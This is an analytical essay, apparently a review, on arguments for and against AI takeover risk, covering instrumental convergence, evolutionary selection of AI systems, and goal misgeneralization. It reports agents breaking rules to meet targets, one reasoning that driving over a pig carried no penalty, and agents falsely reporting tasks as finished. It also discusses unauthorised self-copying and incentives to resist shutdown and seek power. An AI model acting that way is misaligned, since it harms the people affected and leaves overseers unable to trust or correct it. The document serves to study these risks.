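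Thorstad accepts that AI systems will probably be misaligned to some degree. A system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. He says the takeover argument requires much worse misalignment, such as giving far too little weight to people losing control of their future. He thinks language models' moral understanding makes misalignment that severe less likely.

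*Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, develops this idea. A language agent is a program that uses a language model to make plans and stores its goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences. The paper contrasts it with an older system that was supposed to learn to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. Its trainers rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, so it learned to turn the brick upside down. People could give a language agent the instruction in English, along with a rule such as "Do not harm humans". They could also read its plans and stop it if they found a dangerous one.

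Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini illustrate the effect on the risk with Carlsmith's estimates. If people build human-level AI, Carlsmith gives a 40 per cent chance that safe systems will be much harder to build than unsafe ones. If they are, he gives a 65 per cent chance that some systems will seek power, a 40 per cent chance that those systems will then permanently disempower humanity, and a 95 per cent chance that this would be an existential catastrophe. Multiplied together, these figures give a risk of about 10 per cent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cut the first and third figures to a tenth and halve the second, which lowers the risk to about 0.05 per cent. More modest reductions lower it to about 1.9 per cent.

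The main reply is that understanding values is different from having them. Dung points out that the orthogonality thesis allows a superintelligence to be better than anyone at moral reasoning and still not care about morality. A successful con artist often understands the victim's feelings very well. Moral understanding makes a machine much less likely to give people cancer because it misread a request, but the machine could still understand exactly what people want and do something else.

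Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the language model inside an agent couldn't easily pursue secret aims, because nobody tells it that its answers are controlling an agent. That was plausible for the early agents they describe, which used a model to fill in one part of a plan at a time. But developers of modern software agents usually tell the model that it is operating a computer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also worried that companies would invest in reinforcement learning if it produced more capable systems. Companies now use it widely to train language models, so today's agents combine the language-agent design that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini recommended with the training method they hoped to avoid.

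Moral understanding and good motives might still tend to develop together. Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. If so, training that produced great intelligence would usually produce moral sensitivity too. This claim is about what is likely, so it could be true even if the orthogonality thesis is too. Dung answers that engineers can train a system to pursue almost any reward, including a meaningless one. Some systems have learned to go round in circles in a video game because it earned them points. But he says it is an open question whether engineers could train a system with much broader abilities on such a wide range of rewards.

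### Whether models act on their stated values

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models' choices match the values they express. Ten models answered a standard questionnaire about values and then chose between courses of action in 3,000 situations from Reddit. The correlation between their stated values and their choices was only about 0.32, where 1 would be a perfect match. For 47 human participants it was 0.41, so the models were only slightly less consistent than people. The ten models also made almost identical choices, although five were American and five Chinese.

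Thinking for longer doesn't reliably make a language model's advice more consistent with the values it states. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, asked models which values they would encourage in someone facing a dilemma, then had them advise that person. On a consistency scale where random answers score about 0.3 and perfect consistency scores 1, GPT-4o scored 0.45 when it answered at once and 0.42 when it first reasoned step by step. Consistency also fell in two of the other three models and rose slightly in the third.

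These results are weak evidence about takeover. The studies measure values such as tradition, achievement and security, and it isn't a betrayal for a model to praise tradition but advise someone to change careers. *Mind the Gap* (2026) argues that the size of the gap also depends on how researchers ask the questions.

Tests in which models act for themselves are more relevant. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), which now includes models from 2026, puts agents under pressure to meet performance targets, then has the same model judge separately whether its actions were ethical. Grok 4.20 misbehaved in 49 runs and judged its conduct unethical in 46 of them. GPT-5.5 misbehaved in 17 and judged its conduct unethical in 14. Since the models could usually recognise the wrong afterwards, a lack of moral understanding probably doesn't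 fully explain their behaviour.

*HarvestBench* (2026) gives an example of how this can happen. Its agents make deliveries and sometimes find an animal in the way. DeepSeek V3.1 considered that it might be supposed to avoid animals, noticed that its instructions mentioned no penalty, concluded that there was "no downside to driving over the pig", and killed it. When the instructions said that the agents' moral conduct would count towards their evaluation, the six reasoning models killed far fewer animals. In the reasoning quoted from those runs, the models start from what the evaluation rewards, not from concern for the animal. This is roughly what Hume would have predicted, since the models' moral knowledge affected their actions only when it served a goal they already had.

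Bad conduct can also be hard to tell from incompetence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that could use email and run commands on a computer. Several times, an agent reported that it had finished a task when it hadn't. These false reports might have been dishonest or simply mistaken.

The gap between judgement and action isn't inevitable, since Claude Opus 4.7 didn't misbehave in any run of the test with performance targets. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) concludes that whether models act on their own moral judgement depends on post-training, the later stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour. Greater ability doesn't seem to be enough. Llama 4 Maverick, a much weaker model than Gemini 3.1 Pro, misbehaved in 12 runs to Gemini's 35, though a weaker model may be worse at finding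 ways to cheat. These results make it hard to argue that machines will behave well simply because they are intelligent enough to know what is right, although breaking a rule to meet a target is far from seeking power over humanity.

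## Whether selfish motives come from evolution or from intelligence

People seek power over one another partly because their ancestors competed for food, mates and status. AI systems have no such ancestors, and some scientists and philosophers who know evolution well think this removes a main reason to fear takeover. Their argument concerns step 6 (conflicting goals) and step 7 (seeking power over people). Others think evolution gives reason to worry, either because they expect natural selection to act on AI systems too or because they see human evolution as a warning about what training can produce.

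### Pinker on intelligence and dominance

Pinker accepts all the scientific premises that are supposed to lead to worry about AI takeover, yet he calls the fear that AI will subjugate people "chimerical". In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he treats the success of AI as proof that knowledge, reason and purpose need neither a soul nor any special power of nerve tissue. He also explains human motives by natural selection.

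He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and says the goal has to come from somewhere else. In people it came from natural selection, a competitive process that bundled reasoning with drives to dominate rivals and gather resources. A machine with a different history could have the reasoning without the drives. In Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*, he compares the fear of takeover to a fear that jet planes, which fly better than eagles, will swoop down and seize our cattle. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun likewise write in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* that intelligence doesn't generate a drive to dominate, "any more than horns do".

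Even evolved creatures can be intelligent without an urge to dominate. Shermer (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, quotes Pinker's complaint that stories of AI disaster project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Pinker suggested that AI might just as well develop "along female lines", solving problems without wanting to dominate anyone.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from goals in nearly the same way. Bostrom concludes that a brilliant machine needn't be kind, while Pinker concludes that it needn't be domineering, and both can be right. If intelligence doesn't supply a machine's goals, they must come from its training and instructions, and Pinker's argument doesn't show that these will produce safe goals. It defeats only the argument that machines will want to rule because intelligent primates do. A machine might also seek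 power without wanting it for its own sake, because power helps with whatever else it is trying to do.

Pinker's main disagreement is therefore with step 7. He also rejects step 8, the claim that machines would succeed, because he thinks a power-hungry machine would remain "an impotent brain in a vat" unless people built its processors and gave it control of much of the engineered world. And he doubts that step 4 makes sense, since he sees intelligence as a collection of tools for separate problems. His essay describes AI as limited to tasks that need no stepwise or abstract reasoning. Some systems now prove theorems, so that description is out of date, but his point about motives doesn't depend on it.

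### Dennett's changing worries

Dennett also held a physical, computational and thoroughly Darwinian view of the mind. *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* (Brockman, 2019) records a public conversation in which he called people "robots made of robots made of robots" and said that conscious AI was possible in principle. But he added that "we're not going to see it". He compared conscious AI to a bridge across the Atlantic, which would break no law of nature but would cost too much and be foolish to build. He wanted engineers to make intelligent tools rather than artificial colleagues.

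So Dennett rejected step 3, at least for machines that act on goals of their own. Chalmers, the other speaker, liked the idea of limiting AI to tools but doubted people would do it. He pointed out that navigation software used to just show drivers a route, but Tesla then added a button to let the car follow it. Armies and stock traders have stronger reasons than drivers to let a machine act without waiting for them. Chalmers has turned out to be closer to the truth, since companies now sell autonomous software agents.

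Dennett (2015), in *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?*, wrote that the real danger was "clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence". Each step towards this makes sense when people take it. For instance, if a program diagnoses illness better than any doctor, a doctor who overrules it risks a malpractice suit. Ceding authority in this way would be the passive kind of loss of control.

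By 2023 Dennett was much more alarmed, for evolutionary reasons. He told Tufts Now's *Daniel Dennett’s Been Thinking About Thinking—and AI* (2023) that software can evolve because it copies itself accurately and mutates very fast. Rats and pigeons evolved to live well alongside people who don't control their breeding, and feral pigs escaped from people who once did. He said that similarly feral software had already arrived. His greatest fear was that AI systems posing as people would destroy trust. In a passage that Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes, he warned that "counterfeit people" could lead us into "acquiescing to our own subjugation", and that "unlike nuclear bombs, these weapons can reproduce".

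Between 2015 and 2023, Dennett saw large language models, which he said he hadn't anticipated, but he didn't change his mind about physicalism, computation or evolution. Pinker accepts the same three premises and isn't alarmed. Neither of them contradicts himself, so these premises don't entail that takeover is likely, and a person who holds them can become much more or much less worried on empirical grounds.

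### Hendrycks on natural selection among AI systems

Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. His premises are that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour.

Hendrycks bases the first premise on three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin identified as enough for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later individuals must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread more than others. These conditions don't require genes, and Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers, which evolved as users abandoned slow ones and companies copied good ones. In 2022 Microsoft retired Internet Explorer and promoted a browser built on the same technology as its rival Chrome.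 AI systems seem to meet the conditions too, because companies offer different models, build new ones from the code and data of old ones, and imitate whatever sells.

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends anything. Male lions often kill cubs that other males have fathered, because the mother is then readier to mate, and genes for sparing the cubs would soon become rarer. By the same definition, an AI system that takes somebody's job has often behaved selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, adds the example of an AI that helps people build more intelligent systems that they understand less well. The definition is broad enough to include a power loom that puts weavers out of work, so a system can be selfish in this sense without seeking power.

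Hendrycks is more specific about how competition could make things worse. Suppose one company tells its agents not to break the law, while another tells its agents not to get caught breaking it. The second company's agents have more options, so on average they earn more, and other companies copy them. A careful developer can't prevent this by building a well-behaved system, because less careful developers will outsell it. Hendrycks expects many competing systems to improve step by step, so his argument doesn't require an intelligence explosion.

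He supports it with the Price equation, a general description of how selection changes a population. When every copy is exact, it reduces to

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄.

Here z is the amount of some trait that a system has, w is the number of copies it leaves, the bars mark averages, and Cov(w, z) is positive if systems with more of the trait leave more copies. Suppose half of all agents break rules when they benefit from it, and these leave 1.1 copies each on average, while honest agents leave one. The rule-breakers' share rises from 50 per cent to about 52.4 per cent in one generation, and it keeps rising. But if customers and regulators get rid of enough rule-breakers to lower their average to 0.9 copies, their share falls to about 47.4 per cent. The equation holds in both cases, so one has to know who decides what gets copied to tell which case is real.

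### The comparison with dogs

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich disagree with Hendrycks here. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from mating, which made dogs mostly meek and obedient. Selection tends to produce selfishness when it is blind, meaning that nobody chooses which individuals reproduce.

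Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of relying on two meanings of "natural selection". They say he uses a broad meaning, which includes breeding, to show that natural selection applies to AI, and a narrow meaning, which excludes breeding, to infer that AI will be selfish. Hendrycks explains in an appendix that he ignores the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree about biology, but say the difference matters a great deal for predicting how AI will behave.

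Boudry and Friederich consider an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. AI systems meet this test because their developers decide what to build next. GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. Engineers also borrow features from rival products and make large design changes all at once. Boudry and Friederich don't claim that domesticated systems are safe, since people have bred dogs to fight and an army could develop AI systems to kill.

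Hendrycks could reply that competition will force the breeders to select for selfishness. Boudry and Friederich answer that aviation became much safer while airlines competed fiercely, because passengers care about safety. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, legal settlements helped to bankrupt the airline. The comparison is encouraging but incomplete, because a plane crash is public and kills the airline's own customers. An agent that cheats a company's competitors may harm none of the company's customers, and if it cheats well, nobody else finds out. Consumer choice then favours the cheating agent, so courts and regulators have to select against it.

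Breeders also have to recognise the trait they want to remove. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two biologists and an AI researcher, argue in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that as AI systems grow more complex, people will be able to judge them only by their outward behaviour, and so may miss rare catastrophic failures. Suppose a system does something disastrous once in a million tasks. A company that tests it on ten thousand tasks has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing the problem, but if the system then performs a hundred million tasks a day, it will fail about a hundred times a day. Boudry correctly replies that dog breeders worked for thousands of years without knowing about genes, but a dog bred for gentleness that turns vicious can usually harm only a few people before somebody stops it.

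An intelligent system might also work out what its breeders were looking for and pretend to have it. Boudry and Friederich object that a system would pretend only if it already had selfish aims, so pretence can't explain where the selfishness came from. This is a good answer to Hendrycks, but it offers no reassurance if the unwanted aims come from something other than selection, such as a fault in training. Boudry and Friederich explicitly set such cases aside.

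### How AI systems could go feral

Boudry and Friederich think that selfish AI could evolve under some conditions. AI systems would have to copy themselves without human supervision, the copies would have to differ, and they would have to compete for computing time and money over many generations. Selection would then favour the systems that were best at surviving, including those that resisted being switched off. People might release such systems by mistake or in some unforeseen way.

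Someone might also breed selfish machines on purpose. Boudry and Friederich cite the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagined an army breeding the "ultimate soldier" by walling off ten thousand square miles and letting millions of robots fight for control of a factory inside. The winners would use the factory to make more robots like themselves.

Even a system that escaped human control might not be shaped by natural selection. Boudry and Friederich suggest that highly intelligent machines would plan their own successors instead of leaving the matter to chance. Such machines could still be dangerous, because machines that design their own successors against human wishes may already have taken over.

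In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without them. They disagree with Boudry mainly about how close the ecosystem scenarios are. In their reply to him, they report that AI systems have copied themselves without explicit prompting and have made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in other computers, though they acknowledge that the systems didn't evolve this ability. Copying also isn't enough for evolution. Selection can't act on identical copies, so the copies would have to differ in ways that they passed on, and people would have to fail to delete them for long enough.

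If that did happen, AI systems could evolve quickly. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, notes that they could pass on what they had learned and improve by design, whereas animals mostly have to wait for useful mutations.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes a passage from *Evolvable AI* suggesting that the ability to evolve may be a more critical milestone than human-level AI. Bacteria have evolved resistance to antibiotics without any intelligence, and Boudry's Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) notes that people have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox. But something can be very hard to eradicate without being able to govern.

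The two sides largely agree about what to do. Müller and his colleagues want people to keep complete control over AI reproduction, and Boudry supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. The debate also changed both critics' views. In *The Selfish Machine*, a popular version of the argument, Boudry (2025) says he now takes evolutionary scenarios more seriously. Friederich is now less worried about them but still worried about other routes to disaster.

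### The analogy between evolution and training

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, take one of those other routes in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They draw a different lesson from evolution and don't assume that AI systems will compete to survive. Natural selection favoured genes whose carriers left more descendants, yet it produced people who use contraception. It gave people desires for things such as sex and sweet food, which led to descendants in the conditions where our ancestors lived. *Instrumental succession* similarly describes human desires as intermediate goals that serve reproduction. Once people had the technology, they began to satisfy these desires in ways that don't help them leave descendants. For instance, they invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides no energy.

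Yudkowsky and Soares think training will do something similar to AI. A company might reward a chatbot for delighting its users, and the chatbot might come to want something that accompanied users' delight during training. The difference would hardly show while the chatbot was weak. If it became powerful, it might find a substitute that it liked better than real users, much as people found sucralose as a substitute for sugar. MIRI expects human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods anything like today's.

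The analogy with evolution shows that a process can select strongly for one result and still produce minds that want something else. But evolution is a single case, and it differs from training in important ways. The AI researcher Quintin Pope described several of the differences in two 2023 essays, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* and *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*.

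Pope's main point is that evolution acts on genes, while training acts directly on the network that does the thinking. The human genome has about 3 billion letters and the brain has something like 100 trillion connections, so genes can't specify each connection. They specify roughly how the brain learns and what it finds rewarding, and experience then shapes the connections. Gradient descent adjusts the network's connections themselves, so it is more like a child's learning than the evolution of our species.

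This changes how one should understand the taste for ice cream, another of Yudkowsky's examples. People like ice cream because they have eaten it and their brains rewarded them for it. Someone who lived fifty thousand years ago had never eaten it and so had no taste for it. On Pope's account, modern people grew up in the modern environment and learned from it, so the example doesn't show a mind that learned one thing in training and then did another afterward.

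Our ancestors also had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could hardly have made them want it, whereas language models learn what honesty and harm are from their training text. Evolution has no foresight, and when contraception separated sex from reproduction, nobody was there to notice and retrain humanity. Engineers can test an AI system and retrain it if they dislike the results.

These objections greatly weaken the inference from human evolution to AI, especially the prediction that an AI's goals will have almost nothing to do with what its makers rewarded, but they don't remove the worry altogether. Parents who reward honesty sometimes raise a child who has learned not to get caught, so the comparison with growing up isn't entirely comforting. Engineers also can't train a system on every situation it will meet, and they can't safely give it a real opportunity to take control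 to see what it would do.

### Faulty rewards and misplaced goals

Researchers have watched training instil the wrong goals in small systems, so the claim that this can happen doesn't have to rest on evolution. Training does this in two ways.

Reward mis-specification means that the reward itself differs from what the designers want. The best-known example comes from *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI. They wanted a program to win a boat race in a video game, but they rewarded it with the game's score, which goes up when a boat hits targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could keep circling and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, yet it scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average.

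Pinker dismisses larger versions of this problem as "self-refuting". One example is an AI that floods a town because its only goal is to maintain the water level behind a dam. He says such scenarios assume that people are brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it, and that the AI is a genius but makes elementary blunders of misunderstanding. The second objection doesn't fit the boat race, because circling did raise the score. His objection about testing is stronger, since anyone who watched the burning boat would have seen that it wasn't racing properly.

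Goal misgeneralization is harder to catch. The reward is correct, but the system learns a different goal that produces the same behaviour in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with a video game called CoinRun. They rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end. It still avoided obstacles as skilfully as before, so its abilities had carried over to the new levels, but it seemed to have learned the wrong goal.

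Testing on the original levels could not have revealed the fault, because running to the right and fetching the coin looked the same there. Once the researchers knew what was wrong, they put the coin in a random place in just a few per cent of the training levels, and the agent ignored it much less often. With a more capable system, engineers would have to guess which of many details to vary.

Both experiments support step 6, because they show systems with no evolved drives pursuing something their makers didn't want. They don't show how often this will happen in systems that understand human language and have had far more varied training. The errors, such as running past a coin, were also harmless. A mistaken goal becomes dangerous only if it gives a capable system a reason to resist correction or to take control of things that people need.

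## Power as a means to most goals

Almost any goal might give a machine a reason to resist correction. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2016) gives the example of a robot whose goal is to play good chess. It can't play if somebody turns it off, so it should try to stay on. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), from Omohundro's website, takes the example further. If the robot expects its maker to keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to kill the maker, and nothing in its goal weighs against this because its utility function counts only chess.

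Bostrom generalised the argument as instrumental convergence. He listed five subgoals that he thought would help an agent achieve most final goals: staying in operation, keeping its present goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. Each increases what an agent can do, so later writers often treat them all as forms of power.

If the argument works, it supplies step 7, the claim that AI systems will seek power over people, without assuming that machines have selfish motives. The chess robot has none of the evolved drives that Pinker says machines lack. It would get rid of its maker for the same reason it would charge its battery, which is to play more chess.

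### Money and bank robbery

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together:

1. Power would help with a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power.
3. They would probably pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently disempowered.

Thorstad uses money to show that each claim is stronger than the one before. Money would help him with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. So the usefulness of money doesn't determine what he will do to get it. He does pursue money to some extent, since he hopes to receive his salary every month. But few people pursue it in ways that greatly harm others, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. He says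 this is because most people find the prospect unappealing, not only because they expect to fail.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow adds that pursuing something useful has drawbacks. A billion dollars might help him, but he is very unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the money less than the time it would take, and he would probably fail. Some people answer that the drawbacks of acquiring resources would be much smaller for a superintelligence. Gallow replies that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the drawbacks would be small is assuming something about the machine's desires. This is true of some drawbacks but not all. A machine that could earn a fortune in an afternoon would give up less time than a person would, whatever it wanted, but whether it would count harm to people as a drawback does depend on its goals.

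An agent can also want power without wanting it above everything else. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to nation-states. A state that seeks power needn't destroy its rivals, since it may care at least a little about the people who live in them. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because states have conquered their neighbours many times, and an AI that conquered humanity without exterminating it would still have taken over.

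According to *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the claim that power helps with most goals relies on an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and the existing accounts don't support the frightening conclusions. Gallow points out that some definitions of power make the claim true but empty. If power means being able to get what you want without giving anything up, then it is useful, but that doesn't show that superintelligent machines will seek it, just as the usefulness of free birthday candles doesn't show that they will stockpile candles.

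### A theorem about staying switched on

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to replace these informal arguments with a proof. They studied reinforcement learning, in which a reward function gives a number to every situation, or state, that an agent can be in. An optimal agent collects as much reward as possible. They asked what an optimal agent would do under most reward functions, without assuming any particular one.

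Suppose a robot has two buttons. One shuts it down for good, and the other keeps it on, after which it can settle permanently in the kitchen, the garage or the garden. The robot is designed to maximize its average reward in the long run, so only the state it ends up in matters. If each of the four end states is assigned a reward at random, each is equally likely to have the highest. Staying on is therefore best under three quarters of reward functions.

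The result doesn't depend on which four rewards are used, provided they all differ. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four end states, and shutdown gets the highest in six of them. In each of those six, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for the kitchen makes staying on the better choice. The same is true of the garage and the garden. So for every assignment that favours shutdown, there are three that favour staying on. With k end states available instead of three, the share that favours staying on is

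k / (k + 1),

which is 90 per cent for nine end states and 99.9 per cent for 999.

Turner and colleagues prove more general results by swapping rewards this way. They define the power of a state, roughly, as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions. If the rewards in the example are spread evenly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 0.5, because the robot must accept whatever reward shutdown brings. Staying on has a power of 0.75, the average of the best of three such rewards.

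They apply the theorem to the video game *Pac-Man*, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. In one position, the agent dies if it goes left but can reach thousands of end states if it goes any other way. It therefore does better by not going left under most reward functions, even though most of them have nothing to do with the game's usual score. Even without a fear of death, the agent avoids the ghost because it has to stay alive to reach most of the states that might give a high reward.

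Real systems are rarely optimal, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge, but the result doesn't depend much on optimality. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends it to many other ways of making decisions. The result depends instead on whether changing a system's settings can redirect it from one outcome to another. If most outcomes require the system to stay on, then most settings will lead it to stay on, even if it chooses poorly.

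### Why trained goals aren't random draws

The theorem counts reward functions but doesn't show which ones engineers will produce. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward but may find it hard.

Thorstad uses himself as an example. He can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and he values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a man who thinks robbery mildly good and kindness terrible. If he could also blackmail or murder her, most ways of rearranging his values would favour a crime. But that doesn't make him any more likely to commit one, because his upbringing didn't assign his values at random. Thorstad thinks that a superintelligence trained on reasonably good data, with some capacity for moral learning, likewise wouldn't need luck to have decent values.

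This is a serious objection to reading the three quarters in the example as a probability. But a goal that isn't random can still be wrong. Training fairly reliably gave the CoinRun agent the unintended goal of running to the end of the level. Training might also favour power in particular. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) notes that seeking power often leads to useful results, which trainers then reward. If trainers punish power-seeking whenever they notice it, they may reward systems that seek power discreetly. The paper also cites an experiment in which language models tuned to maximise their score in games took the most power-seeking actions. So knowing that training isn't random could raise or lower the estimate, depending on what the training rewards.

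Thorstad's next objection is that the counting depends on how one describes the options. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. Suppose the robot's shutdown button leads to ten kinds of dream instead. Ten of the thirteen end states are now dreams, so random rewards favour Dreamland about 77 per cent of the time. If that were a good prediction, engineers could make machines safe by adding more kinds of dream. A defender may say that a sensible agent would value the dreams about equally because they are so similar. Thorstad agrees, but then we can no longer predict what the agent will do by counting states, and the original argument that agents would avoid shutdown relied on that count.

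The objection shows that counting states alone can't give a probability, but it doesn't show that shutdown is usually as good as staying on. The differences between the kitchen, the garage and the garden matter for many goals, while the differences between the dreams matter for few. To work, the argument needs evidence about which differences matter for the goals that real systems have.

Avoiding shutdown also falls far short of taking over. A robot might do it by hiding, pleading, or being so useful that nobody wants to switch it off. Turner and colleagues conjecture but don't prove that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, and they say that nobody yet formally understands when power-seeking agents would disempower other agents. Thorstad argues that resistance to shutdown belongs later in the argument for takeover risk, because it helps explain why people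 might fail to stop a machine already trying to disempower them, but not why the machine would try.

### Gallow's three biases

Gallow instead grants that a superintelligence, which he calls Sia, might have desires drawn at random, but he concludes that very little would follow from this.

He starts with single decisions between two options. If Sia's desires are random, it is equally likely to prefer either option, whatever they are. This is because every set of desires that favours the first option has an opposite set that favours the second. In the opposite set, every like becomes an equally strong dislike. If someone offers Sia a choice between seizing a power station and dancing the Macarena, knowing that its desires are random doesn't help us predict which it will choose.

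Gallow does find three biases when an agent has more options or faces a series of decisions. One is towards options that leave less to chance. An option with many possible outcomes mixes good ones with bad ones, so it is seldom the best available.

Another bias is towards keeping one's present desires. Suppose Sia will later choose between two prizes if it keeps its desires, but will certainly take the first prize if it lets someone change them. Sia is then comparing the first prize with changed desires to the better of the two prizes with its desires unchanged. If it values these three outcomes independently and in the same random way, it will prefer to keep its desires two times in three. Gallow finds this the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, though *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals at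 all.

The remaining bias is towards choices that allow more choices later. If Sia can take today's prize or wait for one of four others, it will wait four times in five. This is the same arithmetic as in the robot example, so Gallow largely agrees with Turner and colleagues about the mathematics, but not about what it means.

Gallow argues that a bias towards more choices isn't a bias towards survival. He imagines that an AI, Sia, can either press a safe button, which keeps it alive but ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of dying. If it survives the roulette, it faces the same choice again. Most possible plans begin with a round of roulette, so a Sia with random desires is much more likely to play than to press the button. The bias also isn't clearly towards getting rid of people. They might threaten Sia's future choices, but they also create choices, because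 dealing with other agents means making decisions.

He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". Someone who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either. Even if random desires made Sia somewhat more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, both might be very unlikely.

These results seriously weaken the claim that disaster is the default for a machine whose goals are unknown. But in Gallow's general results, an option is just a set of outcomes that Sia may like or dislike. Money and computing power are useful because they improve an agent's later options, whatever those are, so judging whether they are worth pursuing requires comparing the agent's position with and without them.

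### How much risk power is worth

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines power as the ability to influence how probable different outcomes are. One position gives an agent more power than another if the agent can do everything it could do in the other, and more. He proves that an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely than not to prefer the position with more power. If the extra abilities help with any goal at all, the agent is practically certain to prefer it.

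A machine usually has more power if it stays on than if it is switched off. By doing nothing, it can generally get the same result as if it had been switched off, and it can do other things too. This doesn't contradict Gallow, because Tarsney compares survival with death when survival requires no sacrifice, whereas the safe button in Gallow's roulette game takes away the chance to keep playing. Real choices nearly always involve such trade-offs, and Tarsney admits that his two definitions rarely rank those choices exactly.

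Still, his result implies that an agent will accept some risk to gain power, and one can calculate how much. Suppose an agent values its prospects at L if it leaves things as they are, at H if it gains power, and at zero if it tries and fails. If p is the chance of failure, trying is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × H > L.

If H is 0.9 and L is 0.5, the agent should attempt a takeover if the chance of failure is below about 44 per cent. If L is 0.89, it should try only if that chance is below about 1 per cent. So an agent that expects to do well under human control has little reason to attempt a takeover.

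This is why many people who worry about takeover stress large or unlimited goals. A machine whose goal is to fetch a pint of milk gains almost nothing from controlling the world, and Gallow notes that stopping to hoard resources would only delay the task. Bales imagines a machine whose goal is always to win more games of chess, which can always use more computers. For a goal like that, the gap between L and H is enormous. Whether anyone will build machines with such goals is a question about engineering and commerce, but a company might well tell a machine to "make as much money as possible".

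Modest goals aren't always safe. A machine whose goal is to be as sure as possible of delivering the milk could always become a little more certain. Even a tiny gain in certainty would be enough reason to take control if the machine was almost bound to succeed and its goal gave no weight to what happened to people. So whether it has reason to take control depends on how much weight its goal gives to people and how likely it is to succeed, as well as on how ambitious the goal is.

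*The Veto Variable* (September 2026) tries to avoid the argument about random goals by considering only goals that need a period of continued operation, such as running a factory for a year. If somebody shuts the machine down in March, it achieves less of that goal. This follows from the goal itself, so the argument doesn't need to assume that the goal was drawn at random. The paper concedes that this gives the machine an incentive to avoid shutdown but doesn't predict what the machine will do, because the argument doesn't establish how strong that incentive is compared with the machine's other goals.

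Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what an agent with unknown goals will prefer. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One position lets an agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. Another lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. An agent that dreads a single outcome and is content with the others should choose the first position, where it is certain to avoid that outcome. An agent that wants only one outcome should choose the second, which gives it a 25 per cent chance instead of 11 per cent.

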